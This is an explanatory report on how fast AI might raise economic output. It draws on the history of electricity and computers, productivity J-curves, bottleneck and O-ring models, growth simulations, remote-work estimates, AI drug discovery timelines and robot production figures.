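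Firms also tended to use computers the way the Taftville mill used its motor. Many connected new personal computers to an old mainframe and used them as little more than its screens and keyboards. Office workers produced better-looking reports and invented new kinds of document, such as the slide presentation, but the division of work among them stayed much the same.

Economists had two other explanations. One was that statisticians were failing to measure the gains. David and Wright give the example of 24-hour airline booking, which customers valued but did not appear in the output figures. The other was that enthusiasts had oversold computers. David preferred to explain the delay by slow reorganisation, but warned that nothing guaranteed that reorganisation would succeed, since firms could spend years on ways of working that they later abandoned.

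Then productivity growth picked up. In January 2000 David reported that output per hour was growing by nearly 2% a year, though even optimistic economists were waiting to see whether this would last. It lasted only a few more years. Syverson (2022), in slides titled *The Productivity J-Curve*, reports that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. In Australia it fell from 2.2% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.2% in 2005–2021.

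The productivity boom from electricity had also faded. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, grew by 5.3% a year in American manufacturing in the 1920s and by about 2% a year from 1929 to 1937, though the Depression makes the second figure hard to interpret. Still, with both electricity and computers, reorganisation seems to have brought one large gain rather than permanently faster growth.

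### The productivity J-curve

Electricity and computers are general-purpose technologies, meaning that people use them across most industries and build further inventions on them. To benefit much from one, a firm usually also needs complementary investment in training, data, software and reorganisation. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) point out that national accounts measure much of this investment badly. They use a model to show how this mismeasurement can make productivity look too low at first and too high later.

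Suppose a firm with 100 workers makes goods worth $10 million a year. It buys an AI system, and for two years ten workers stop making goods to clean up the firm's data, write new procedures and train their colleagues. Production falls to $9 million a year. The ten workers are creating something worth perhaps $1 million a year, but nobody sells it, so statisticians see the same number of people making less. In the third year the ten go back to making goods, and with the new procedures the 100 workers make $11.5 million worth.

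| Year | Goods produced | Productivity as statisticians measure it | Productivity with the reorganisation counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | $9 million | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | $9 million | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | $11.5 million | 115 | 111 |

The last column needs some explanation. By the third year, the firm has put $2 million of staff time into reorganising. If that investment must earn 20% a year to be worthwhile, $0.4 million of the year's output is a return on it, as rent is a return on a building. Only the remaining $11.1 million should count towards productivity. Official figures would show a 10% fall and then a 28% jump, but productivity really stayed flat for the first two years and then rose 11%. On a graph, the official figures dip and then climb past their starting point, roughly like a J.

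Correcting for computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that total factor productivity in the United States was 15.9% higher by the end of 2017 than official figures indicated. This large correction probably does not fully explain Solow's puzzle. Spread evenly over the 30 years after his remark, it would add about half a percentage point to annual growth, but in David's figures, growth in total factor productivity fell by nearly two percentage points between the post-war boom and 1988–1996.

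The J-curve is also easy to misuse. A useless technology would produce the same early dip, because firms would still spend time and money trying to make it work. Weak productivity figures in the early years of AI are therefore poor evidence of whether it will eventually raise output. It would be more informative to compare firms that have reorganised around AI with similar firms that bought the same tools but did not reorganise.

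### How long other technologies took

Economists have looked for this pattern in many technologies besides electricity and computers. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but they adopted newer technologies sooner. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin estimated average adoption lags of about 120 years for steam and motor ships and about seven years for the internet.

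If AI continued that trend, its lag would be very short. By this measure it already is, since people in most countries could use ChatGPT within months of its release. But the lag measures how soon a technology arrives in a country, not how soon it raises output there. Comin and Mestieri also found that poor countries were catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies but falling further behind in how intensively they used them.

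Britain was slow to build large power stations and a national grid, but it then electrified quickly, and by the end of the 1930s its factories had caught up with American ones in their use of electric power. David and Wright attribute the speed to copying, since a late adopter can avoid the pioneer's mistakes. Yet total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, far below the American rate in the 1920s. David and Wright suspect that the United States did better because its schools and managers had prepared it better for the new factories.

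### Does the comparison hold for AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, forecast that AI will take decades to transform the economy, partly because earlier technologies spread slowly. They expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because regulators and managers there have good reason to move slowly. On this view, a company that gives its staff a chatbot but leaves their jobs unchanged is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old drive shaft.

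One objection is that several causes of the electrical delay are missing or weaker for AI. In 1909 factories still generated 64% of the electricity for their motors, according to Devine, whereas most firms today rent AI over the internet, using computers they already own. AI does require new data centres, and *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of about $765 billion in AI-related investment this year. But AI and cloud companies do most of that building, so an accounting firm does not have to wait until its office wears out to adopt AI. It also doesn't always need new tools, because an AI agent can often use software designed for people, whereas a belt-driven lathe had to be altered before it could take a motor.

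AI can also help with its own installation. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to do the engineering and installation work for free, because the gains from unit drive did not come automatically. An AI agent can already do part of the equivalent work, such as writing code that connects two old databases, drafting new procedures and answering employees' questions about them. In the 100-worker firm example, AI might let three people reorganise the firm instead of ten, which would make the dip much shallower.

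How much AI's help would shorten the delay depends on what causes the delay. Engineers had largely worked out the advantages of unit drive by 1901, about two decades before it became common, so more expert advice would not have helped much. Manufacturers were waiting for old buildings to wear out, for cheap power and for better machine tools. AI's help should matter most where firms are short of skilled technical staff. It should matter least where managers have to decide whose department will shrink, or where a hospital and its insurer have to agree on who pays for a missed tumour, since they might take a year to sign an agreement that an AI could draft in a minute.

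*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* makes a different complaint. It argues that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a precedent, because people whose muscles were no longer needed could work with their brains, and it is unclear what they would do once machines took over brain work as well. This is a serious point about how large the effects could be, but it is less relevant to how soon they would come, unless the AI also replaces the people who decide whether to adopt it.

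David and Wright themselves warned in 1999 against predicting the future of computers from the history of electricity. They thought the history gave good reason not to be disappointed in computers yet, but no basis for predicting that a boom must come, or when. The history makes it likely that AI's largest gains will come from reorganising work, but it does not show that this has to take forty years. A software company that needs no one's permission to change how it works could reorganise in a year or two, though decades are still plausible for hospitals, courts and schools.

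New firms might adopt AI faster than established ones, because they have nothing to reorganise. Power companies found it much easier to sell electric drive to manufacturers building a new plant than to those who already generated their own power. A new accounting firm could likewise assign work to AI from its first day, without retraining anyone or replacing old software. It would still have to win clients from established firms, and many clients may prefer an accountant they have trusted for years.

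## Why can large gains on some tasks add up to small gains overall?

Most products and services take several steps, and a machine that does some of them instantly still has to wait for the rest. Even a new accounting firm, with nothing to reorganise, cannot file a tax return until the client has found the receipts. Allowing for such waits, economists' estimates of the overall gain range from too small to notice to growth without limit. The estimates differ mainly because economists disagree about how easily one kind of work can replace another, and about whether any task the economy cannot do without will still be left to people.

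### The steps AI leaves alone

Say a tax return takes ten hours, five to enter figures and five to get answers from the client. If AI enters the figures instantly, the return takes five hours, which is twice as fast. In general, removing a share *s* of the time multiplies the speed by 1/(1 − *s*), which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law.

| Share of the time AI removes | Time left out of ten hours | Speed |
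|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 hours | 2 times |
| 90% | 1 hour | 10 times |
| 99% | 6 minutes | 100 times |

A firm could automate a process steadily for years with little gain and then see a huge jump in speed near the end. If the process takes ten hours, removing the first five only doubles its speed. Increasing the time removed from 90% to 99% saves just 54 minutes but makes the process ten times faster.

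Making a fast step even faster also adds little. If AI did the data entry ten times as fast, the whole return would be finished 1.8 times as fast, and even instant data entry would only make it twice as fast. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* makes the same point about an imagined economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster and does nothing for construction, the economy may only double.

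An economy is more flexible than a single tax return, though, because an accountant can work on another client's return while one client looks for receipts. People also change what they buy, and firms change how they make things, when one input becomes much cheaper than another.

### How easily one input replaces another

Economists measure this flexibility by the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma). It is the percentage change in the ratio in which firms use two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. It is close to zero for left and right shoes, since extra left shoes can't replace a missing right one, and very high for two brands of petrol.

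The usual way to put σ into a model is the constant-elasticity production function. With two inputs it is

Y = [a·X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·X₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is output, X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of the two inputs, and *a*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on X₁. Let X₁ be the work AI can do and X₂ the work it can't. The weights are equal, and both amounts start at 1.

If σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = 1/(0.5/X₁ + 0.5/X₂). As X₁ grows, 0.5/X₁ shrinks towards zero and output approaches 2, so even an infinite amount of AI work only doubles output. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes Y = √(X₁·X₂). Then 1,000 times as much AI work multiplies output by √1,000, or about 32, and output can keep growing without limit as AI work increases.

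| Elasticity σ | Output with 1,000 times as much AI work | Output with unlimited AI work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 1.35 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times | unlimited |
| 2 | 266 times | unlimited |

Two economists could therefore agree completely about what AI can do and still disagree a hundredfold about what it will do to output.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) derives a version that uses figures from the national accounts. If tasks that now account for a share *s* of GDP become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, GDP rises by a factor of (1/(1−*s*))^(σ/(1−σ)). At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, which gives the tax-return formula again. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so infinite free software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, or 0.9% if σ is 0.3.

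They then consider all cognitive work, which they assume earns half of all labour income, or a third of GDP. At σ = 0.3, making it infinitely productive raises GDP by about 19% (they report 18%). At σ = 0.5 the gain is 50%, and at 0.75 GDP more than triples. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises a later article by Charles Jones in which AI replaces 50% of all inputs and GDP again rises by only 19%. The formula gives that result if σ is 0.2, so lowering σ from 0.3 to 0.2 offsets raising the automated share from a third to a half.

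The assumption that nothing else changes lowers the estimate considerably, because it in effect leaves every displaced office worker idle. Suppose instead that cognitive labour, other labour and capital each account for a third of GDP, and that the displaced workers double the amount of other labour. At σ = 0.3, the gain rises from 19% to about 48%. That is optimistic, since an accountant, for example, may not make a good electrician. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from Epoch AI, likewise implies that bottlenecks hold growth back more when workers are slow to move to the tasks that AI can't do.

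The evidence for a low elasticity is decent but indirect. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which found an average of 0.3, and two other studies with values between 0.4 and 0.7. In their model, the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these figures because firms can also respond to high wages by automating more tasks. They also note that the share of business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as one would expect if σ is below 1.

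The economist William Baumol described this pattern in the 1960s. When one industry becomes far more productive than the rest, its products get cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. Services that improve slowly, such as teaching and nursing, take up a growing share, so they increasingly determine how fast the economy grows.

Still, these estimates come from decades in which computers could do only a few kinds of work, and an unlimited supply of AI labour is far outside the data. Elasticities can also change. If one input becomes nearly free, people can make a lot of money by finding ways to use it in place of an expensive one, as when a video call replaces a business flight.

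Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is smaller than most of these because it covers only AI's likely effects within ten years. According to Jones and Tonetti, Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. The basic method is to multiply the share of the economy's work that AI takes on by the average cost saving on that work. For example, if AI took on 5% of the work and cut the cost of that work by 15%, the gain would be 0.75% over the decade.

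Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices and estimated instead that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or about 7% over the decade. Both estimates depend on how much work AI takes on, so neither would apply to an AI that could do most cognitive work. People who cite Acemoglu's estimate as evidence that AGI would change little are misusing it.

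### A chain is as strong as its weakest link

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because cold weather had made its O-rings, the rubber seals between two parts, too brittle to work. The economist Michael Kremer named a 1993 model of production after them. In the O-ring model, output depends on the product of the quality of every step:

Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each *q* is the share of the product's full value that survives that step. *The O-Ring Theory of DevOps* (2015) says the model applies when one bad step spoils the whole product and quantity cannot make up for quality. For example, two mediocre chefs cannot replace one great chef.

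If a task has ten steps whose qualities multiply, and each has a quality of 0.9, output is 0.9¹⁰, or 35% of its maximum. If AI does nine of the steps perfectly, output rises only to 90%, because a person still does the tenth. Raising the quality of that step from 0.9 to 0.95 would have added about 2 percentage points before the automation, but adds 5 afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes David Autor's 2015 argument that when machines make some steps more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

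Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker's time is limited. An architect might spend eight hours on four tasks, two hours on each. If a machine takes over one task and does it as well as the architect did, the architect can spend 2 hours 40 minutes on each of the other three, a third more than before. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* sets out the model, in which quality is proportional to time. The three gains multiply, so output rises by a factor of (4/3)³, or about 2.4. Output would rise even if the machine did its task only half as well as the architect had.

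It is generous to assume that quality rises in proportion to time, since few drawings get a third better when someone spends a third longer on them. If quality rose only with the square root of time, output would increase by 54%, and the machine would have to be at least 65% as good as the architect. The effect would still run in the same direction, and it probably helps explain why employers still want radiologists.

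Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise workers' incomes. They also conclude that the usual indices of "exposure" to AI, which add up the tasks in a job that AI could do, overstate how many people AI will displace. But in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans cautions that employment can still fall. If AI does 90% of a lawyer's work and clients don't want more legal services, firms will need fewer lawyers, however valuable each one's remaining work becomes.

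Automating the last task in a job is also especially valuable to the employer. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* compares two firms that could each spend $10 million to automate one task. The first firm would still need its worker for 19 other tasks, while the second would save the whole wage because no other tasks are left. So a job could become better paid for years as AI took over more of it, and then disappear quite suddenly.

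Tasks also depend on each other in ways that a list of tasks doesn't show. In an interview with Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell describes an example from Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI, who had to write him an email and then discuss it with him on a video call. An AI could have written the email faster, but Mishkin would then have had to learn its wording before the call, so it was quicker to write the email herself. The AI would have saved her no time unless it could also handle the call, in which case she wouldn't have had to spend time on either task.

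*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reaches a similar result by modelling work as a sequence of steps. Automating one step is much more worthwhile if AI can also do the neighbouring steps, so gains arrive only once AI can handle a longer run of them. If this is right, the small effects seen so far are weak evidence about the effects a somewhat better model would have.

Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but speed up its risks, because the benefits depend on the whole chain, while breaking one link can do great damage. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might add little to GDP, yet someone could use it to hack the financial system.

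### Checking as the new bottleneck

Computers were subject to weak links too, but they still produced a burst of productivity growth around 2000. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist who studies automation, argues that AI will struggle to match even that. He notes that email, spreadsheets and search engines made it faster to find, store and send information. These tools could pass on someone's mistakes, but they did not make up arithmetic or sources.

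A language model can make plausible-looking mistakes in the work it produces, so someone responsible for the result has to check it. That person needs the expertise that the AI was supposed to replace. Frey calls this the "verification tax". In April the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for invented citations in an emergency motion, which its own reviewers had missed and opposing counsel had caught.

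In the speed formula, this tax is part of the time that AI doesn't save. In the earlier example of a 60-minute task, setup and checking took 25 minutes, so even a perfect model could make the work at most 60/25, or 2.4, times faster. Frey cites the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu, who argue that as the cost of doing work falls towards zero, people's limited capacity to check it becomes the constraint. Firms could make this worse by hiring fewer junior lawyers and analysts, since today's juniors would have the expertise to check AI's work in ten years.

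The size of the tax depends on the work. Frey contrasts a large study of customer support with METR's early trial. In customer support, where answers are fairly standard, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14%. In METR's trial, AI slowed experienced developers down, but METR's later trial points towards a speed-up, so the evidence for a slowdown is now weaker.

A bigger weakness is that Frey compares AI with earlier software, when a colleague is a better comparison for something as capable as AGI. Colleagues also make plausible mistakes, but a senior partner doesn't redo all of a trusted associate's research. Firms check new staff closely at first, check them less as they build a track record, and buy insurance against the errors that get through. They could treat AI the same way if its errors became rare and predictable enough. Frey thinks the audit trails, standards and insurance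 this requires will take much longer to develop than new models, which seems likely in law and medicine.

### From one-off gains to growth

The calculations so far describe a single jump in output. Growth over decades also depends on new ideas, which AI might help produce. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones, applies the weak-link model to research as well as to ordinary production.

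Suppose AI takes over some research tasks and people keep the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, meaning that more work on one task is a poor substitute for work on another. The human researchers then remain the bottleneck. For example, a laboratory whose AI reads every new paper still needs someone to move fluids between test tubes. Research speeds up for a while and the economy ends up richer, but in the standard case its long-run growth rate does not change.

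Growth can stay higher if machines keep taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, because the same number of researchers can then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If the elasticity is exactly 1, much less automation is enough. In one of the chapter's examples, growth becomes explosive when machines do only half of the tasks in production and half of those in research, provided that new ideas raise output strongly enough.

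Jones and Tonetti estimate from American data since 1950 that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most growth therefore came from moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, total factor productivity would have grown at least 87% less since then.

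They then simulate two futures, both with σ at 0.3. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than under steady growth. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% by 2040, or 13% in newer slides by Jones. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people always do some of the necessary tasks. The second simulation is an extreme case, and growth in it starts above 4%, about twice the American trend.

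The weakest part of this work is the count of automated tasks. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken them over by each decade. By this count, the automated share was about 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti themselves call the measurement "heroic". If automation had gone half as fast, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage across private business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

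The slow scenario has three versions, each with a different assumption about the last tasks. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes in the long run. If people keep 3% of tasks forever, growth falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. If the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth climbs very slowly towards 19% a year. The three paths look the same for the first 75 years, so if the world resembles this scenario, nobody could tell from GDP figures during that time which future was coming.

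### When machines do the last task

All of these limits on growth depend on people still doing some necessary task. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general labour around the end of this decade, and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. It estimates that Jones's slow scenario puts such robots in the 2040s or later, and that this difference in timing explains nearly all of the disagreement about growth.

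Jones and Tonetti's own model supports much of this. People are a bottleneck because an economy cannot quickly make more of them, whereas machines can build more machines. The model assumes that each year the economy invests 20% of its output and 5% of its capital wears out. At the start, $100 of capital produces $40 of output a year. The economy therefore invests $8, of which $5 replaces worn-out machines and $3 adds to the capital stock, which grows by 3%.

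Today, if we added machines without adding workers, each machine would soon produce less. If machines did every task, that would no longer happen, and better machines would mean faster growth. Doubling each machine's output would raise the growth rate from 3% to 11%, and doubling it again would raise the rate to 27%.

Automating all research as well has an even more extreme result. If technology at first improves by 2% a year, and this rate doubles whenever the level of technology doubles, the level will double after 25 years, again after another 12.5 and again after 6.25, and it will pass every finite number before year 50. Aghion and colleagues derive this kind of explosion from their model. No real economy will have infinite income, so some limit missing from the model would slow growth first.

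Trammell suggests that engineers can improve an assembly line only so much in five minutes, however many of them work on it. But he adds that this limit comes partly from how slowly people share what they know, and AIs might coordinate much better.

Even if machines can eventually do every task, the last ones may take a long time to automate. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy where machines improve as they gather data, and the share of tasks that people do shrinks ever more slowly. Growth in the model still becomes explosive once capital can accumulate, though wages stagnate in the long run.

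Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that people seem likely to keep for decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Bayesian Investor replies that the only tasks that matter are those the economy needs in order to expand. This is right about sport, since steel production doesn't depend on whether footballers are human. It is less convincing about care, because if people insist on human carers, care will take up a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. Measured GDP growth could then be modest even while factories and laboratories grew very fast.

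The elasticity (σ) still matters, because machines need land, energy and materials. Suppose these account for 10% of costs, their supply is fixed and everything else becomes unlimited. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, output would grow by an enormous but finite factor of 10 if σ is 0.5, and by a factor of only 2.7 if σ is 0.3.

However, machines could increase the supply of energy and materials by building power stations, opening mines and recycling scrap, so for a long time these limits might slow growth without stopping it. Land is harder to expand. Taller buildings and higher crop yields get more out of existing land, but they don't add land in desirable places such as the coast.

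## How much can an AI achieve without a body?

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for decades. Several of these, such as rewiring a renovated building, need hands, which an AI in a data centre doesn't have. Some people claim that intelligence can't fully develop without a body. A separate claim is that an AI without a body can't change much, however intelligent it is.

Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, defend the first claim. They also argue that, because there is no agreed test for AGI, a system that works only with language would never convince people that it was AGI. Models without bodies have since become very good at mathematics and programming, so some kinds of intelligence don't need a body, though others might, such as knowing how hard to grip an egg.

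The second claim could be true even if the first is false. An architect who never leaves the office can design a hospital, but somebody else has to build it. The economic effect of an AI without a body depends on how much of the economy's work is like the architect's rather than the builder's.

### Jobs that fit through a screen

A rough measure of what an AI could achieve without a body is the share of jobs that people can do from home, since an AI with a computer and a phone line has the same access as a remote worker. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) judged whether each American occupation could be fully remote, and found that 37% of jobs could. These jobs pay better than average, so they account for 46% of wages.

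Measured by wages, 54 of every 100 units of human labour are on-site today. If AI did all remote work for free and the people who used to do it took on-site jobs, all 100 would be on-site, and on-site output would rise by a factor of 100/54, or about 1.85. If the economy also needed remote and on-site work in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, AI would supply the matching amount of remote work and total output would rise by the same factor.

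That figure depends heavily on what becomes of the displaced workers.

| What the former remote workers do | Total output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No change |
| On-site jobs, where each produces as much as their old wage suggests | 1.85 times |
| On-site jobs, where each produces as much as an average on-site worker | 1.59 times |
| The same, but everyone has to share the existing tools, vehicles and buildings | 1.36 times |

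The third row counts jobs instead of wages (100/63). The last row uses a standard formula in which equipment contributes a third of output. Retraining would also take time. Even the full 1.85-fold increase, spread over 20 years, would add only about 3 percentage points a year to growth. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but it would end once everyone had moved to new jobs.

The estimate could be too high for another reason. According to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*, Dingel and Neiman consider 37% an upper bound, and only about 5% of Americans worked from home before the pandemic. In an article for CEPR, an economics research network, they also warn against using their figures to estimate output. People may be more or less productive at home, and remote and on-site jobs probably depend on each other. A site manager, for instance, can do the paperwork anywhere but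 learns what to write by walking around the site.

The 1.85 figure could also be far too low. Many on-site jobs include work that AI could take over, such as a nurse's record-keeping. People could buy more of what AI makes cheaply, so the proportions need not stay fixed. Most importantly, the calculation leaves out the effect of new ideas. If AI designed a better way to build houses, the same number of builders would finish more of them.

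Dingel and Neiman applied their method to 85 other countries and found that the poorer ones have fewer jobs that people can do from home. An AI without a body could therefore do less in poorer countries, at least directly.

### Industries that software has hardly touched

The economist Eli Dourado reaches a similar conclusion by looking at large industries one at a time. He argues that the main obstacle in housing is the rules on what people may build on their land. Regulation holds up new power stations and transport projects more than a lack of technology does. In medicine, the cost of a clinical trial has risen from about $10,000 per patient to $500,000, mostly because the industry is badly run. AI could transform the media, but the media market is perhaps only 2% of world GDP.

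As a teenager, Dourado watched one of the first online videos, a clip of a surfer that played at about one frame per second, and decided that online video would never work. That was wrong, but Dourado thinks it would have been right to predict that online video would never add much to economic growth.

Most of these obstacles have little to do with bodies. A building project would need planning permission even if robots did the work, so Dourado's argument also applies to an AI with a body, however cheap and skilful robots become. The argument is weaker where paperwork causes the delay, since an AI might prepare an environmental study in a day. But a faster study wouldn't help where the delay comes from neighbours who don't want a power line.

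### Marginal returns to intelligence

In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), Amodei proposes a more general way to think about such limits. Economists ask how much extra output one more worker or machine would bring, and he suggests asking how much being smarter would help with a particular task, and how soon. The answer depends on what else the task needs, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots.

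*Machines of Loving Grace* identifies five other things that can hold progress back. First, some processes in the outside world are slow, such as cell growth, which takes days however clever the biologist is. Second, data may be missing, and nobody can deduce the result of an experiment that depends on something no one has measured. Third, some systems, such as the weather, are so complex that even a very good model can't predict them far ahead. Fourth, people can refuse to cooperate, or the law can require their involvement. Fifth, physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lets users vary these five constraints by field.

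A body would help with only some of these limits. Robots could run a thousand experiments at once, which would produce the missing data sooner, but they couldn't make cells divide faster.

Some LessWrong readers of Amodei's essay object that he can't know these limits are firm. They argue that with vastly more researchers, human or artificial, someone might find a way around most of them. This seems plausible for experiments, since a good enough simulation of a cell could replace many of the tests biologists now run, though building it would first take a lot of laboratory data. It is harder to see how intelligence alone would shorten a one-year study of whether a drug is safe to take for a year.

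### From a protein on a screen to a drug in a patient

Medicine shows several of these limits at once. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) noted that AI had advanced more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics because biology depends on laboratory work. Since then, AI has become much better at the biology work done on a computer.

In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described proteins that general-purpose models had designed using only reasoning and code. The first experiment aimed to make small proteins that would bind to one of five targets. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, then specialised biology models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that 35 of the 322 designs tested (10.9%) bound to their targets,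 with at least one success for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19%, but the experiments were separate, so the comparison is only rough.

The second experiment was easier because the models had to rewrite parts of existing antibodies instead of inventing a protein. They wrote 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies), and 70% bound to their targets. They also redesigned pieces of five antibodies already used as treatments, and 66% of the 272 new versions still bound.

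A hit rate of 11% is very useful if a laboratory can test a few hundred candidates cheaply. But nobody knew which 35 of the 322 proteins would bind to their targets until people had made and tested them. Even a protein that binds perfectly can be toxic or break down before it reaches the right organ.

Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung-scarring disease, is much further along. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the drug. The company says that with its AI tools, it takes an average of 13 months to go from starting a project to choosing a drug candidate, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that after that point, development moves at the usual pace.

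In September, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large final trial before a company applies for approval (Insilico Medicine, 2026). *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) describes a plan for 320 patients at about 50 sites to take either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. If everything goes well, regulators could approve the drug in September 2030.

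| Step | Planned dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting patients | September 2026 to November 2028 | 26 |
| Treating the last patients and analysing the results | November 2028 to December 2029 | 13 |
| Preparing the application | December 2029 to March 2030 | 3 |
| Review by regulators | March to September 2030 | 6 |

Insilico identified the drug's target at the end of 2019, so approval would come almost 11 years later. An AI that could design a drug candidate in an afternoon instead of 13 months would shorten the whole process by about a tenth.

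However, the year of treatment is the only strictly biological part of this timetable. Finding patients takes more than half of the 48 months, and a better AI could probably help with that by searching medical records or arranging for more hospitals to take part. If recruitment took six months, approval could come in early 2029. The median patient survives only two to four years after diagnosis, so that difference would matter a great deal to many people with the disease.

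AI could also help by choosing better drugs to test. Most drugs that enter trials fail. If better candidates doubled the success rate, patients would get twice as many new drugs from the same number of trials, although each trial would take as long as before. When Insilico published the results of its earlier trial, no drug discovered with AI had yet passed every stage of clinical testing, so it is too early to say whether AI finds better candidates or only finds them faster.

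### What robots can do in 2026

A body would let AI do at least the laboratory work, and much of the on-site work that the 1.85 estimate leaves to people. The world already makes many robots, but few resemble a general-purpose worker. Denain and Rivière estimated robot production in their 2026 report for Epoch AI, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Main uses |
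|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | Research and marketing |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | Inspection and security |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | Electronics and car factories |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | Many, with a recent surge in military use |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | Mostly vacuum cleaners |

The types of robot sold in large numbers do a narrow job in a predictable setting. A robotic arm in a car factory repeats a programmed movement with more precision and force than any human arm, but someone has to place each part in the position it was programmed for. Most humanoid robots still can't do much useful work. Their production is doubling quickly, but from a tiny base, and most go to buyers who don't need them to be useful, so Denain and Rivière don't expect the trend to be a reliable guide.

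Price is not the main obstacle to replacing workers with robots. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and that Tesla is reportedly aiming to sell its full-sized Optimus for $20,000. A $30,000 robot that could replace a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. Even at a third of a person's speed for 40 hours a week, it would do so in about a year and a half, not counting repairs and supervision. If such robots could do ordinary jobs, companies would already be buying millions of them.

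Robots lack skill in unfamiliar places. Binder reports that new systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. They learn partly from recordings of people operating robots by remote control. Developers could train language models on billions of pages that people had already written, but nobody had been recording how hands move. Robot companies therefore have to produce much of their own data. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel complains that they have to go into a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes.

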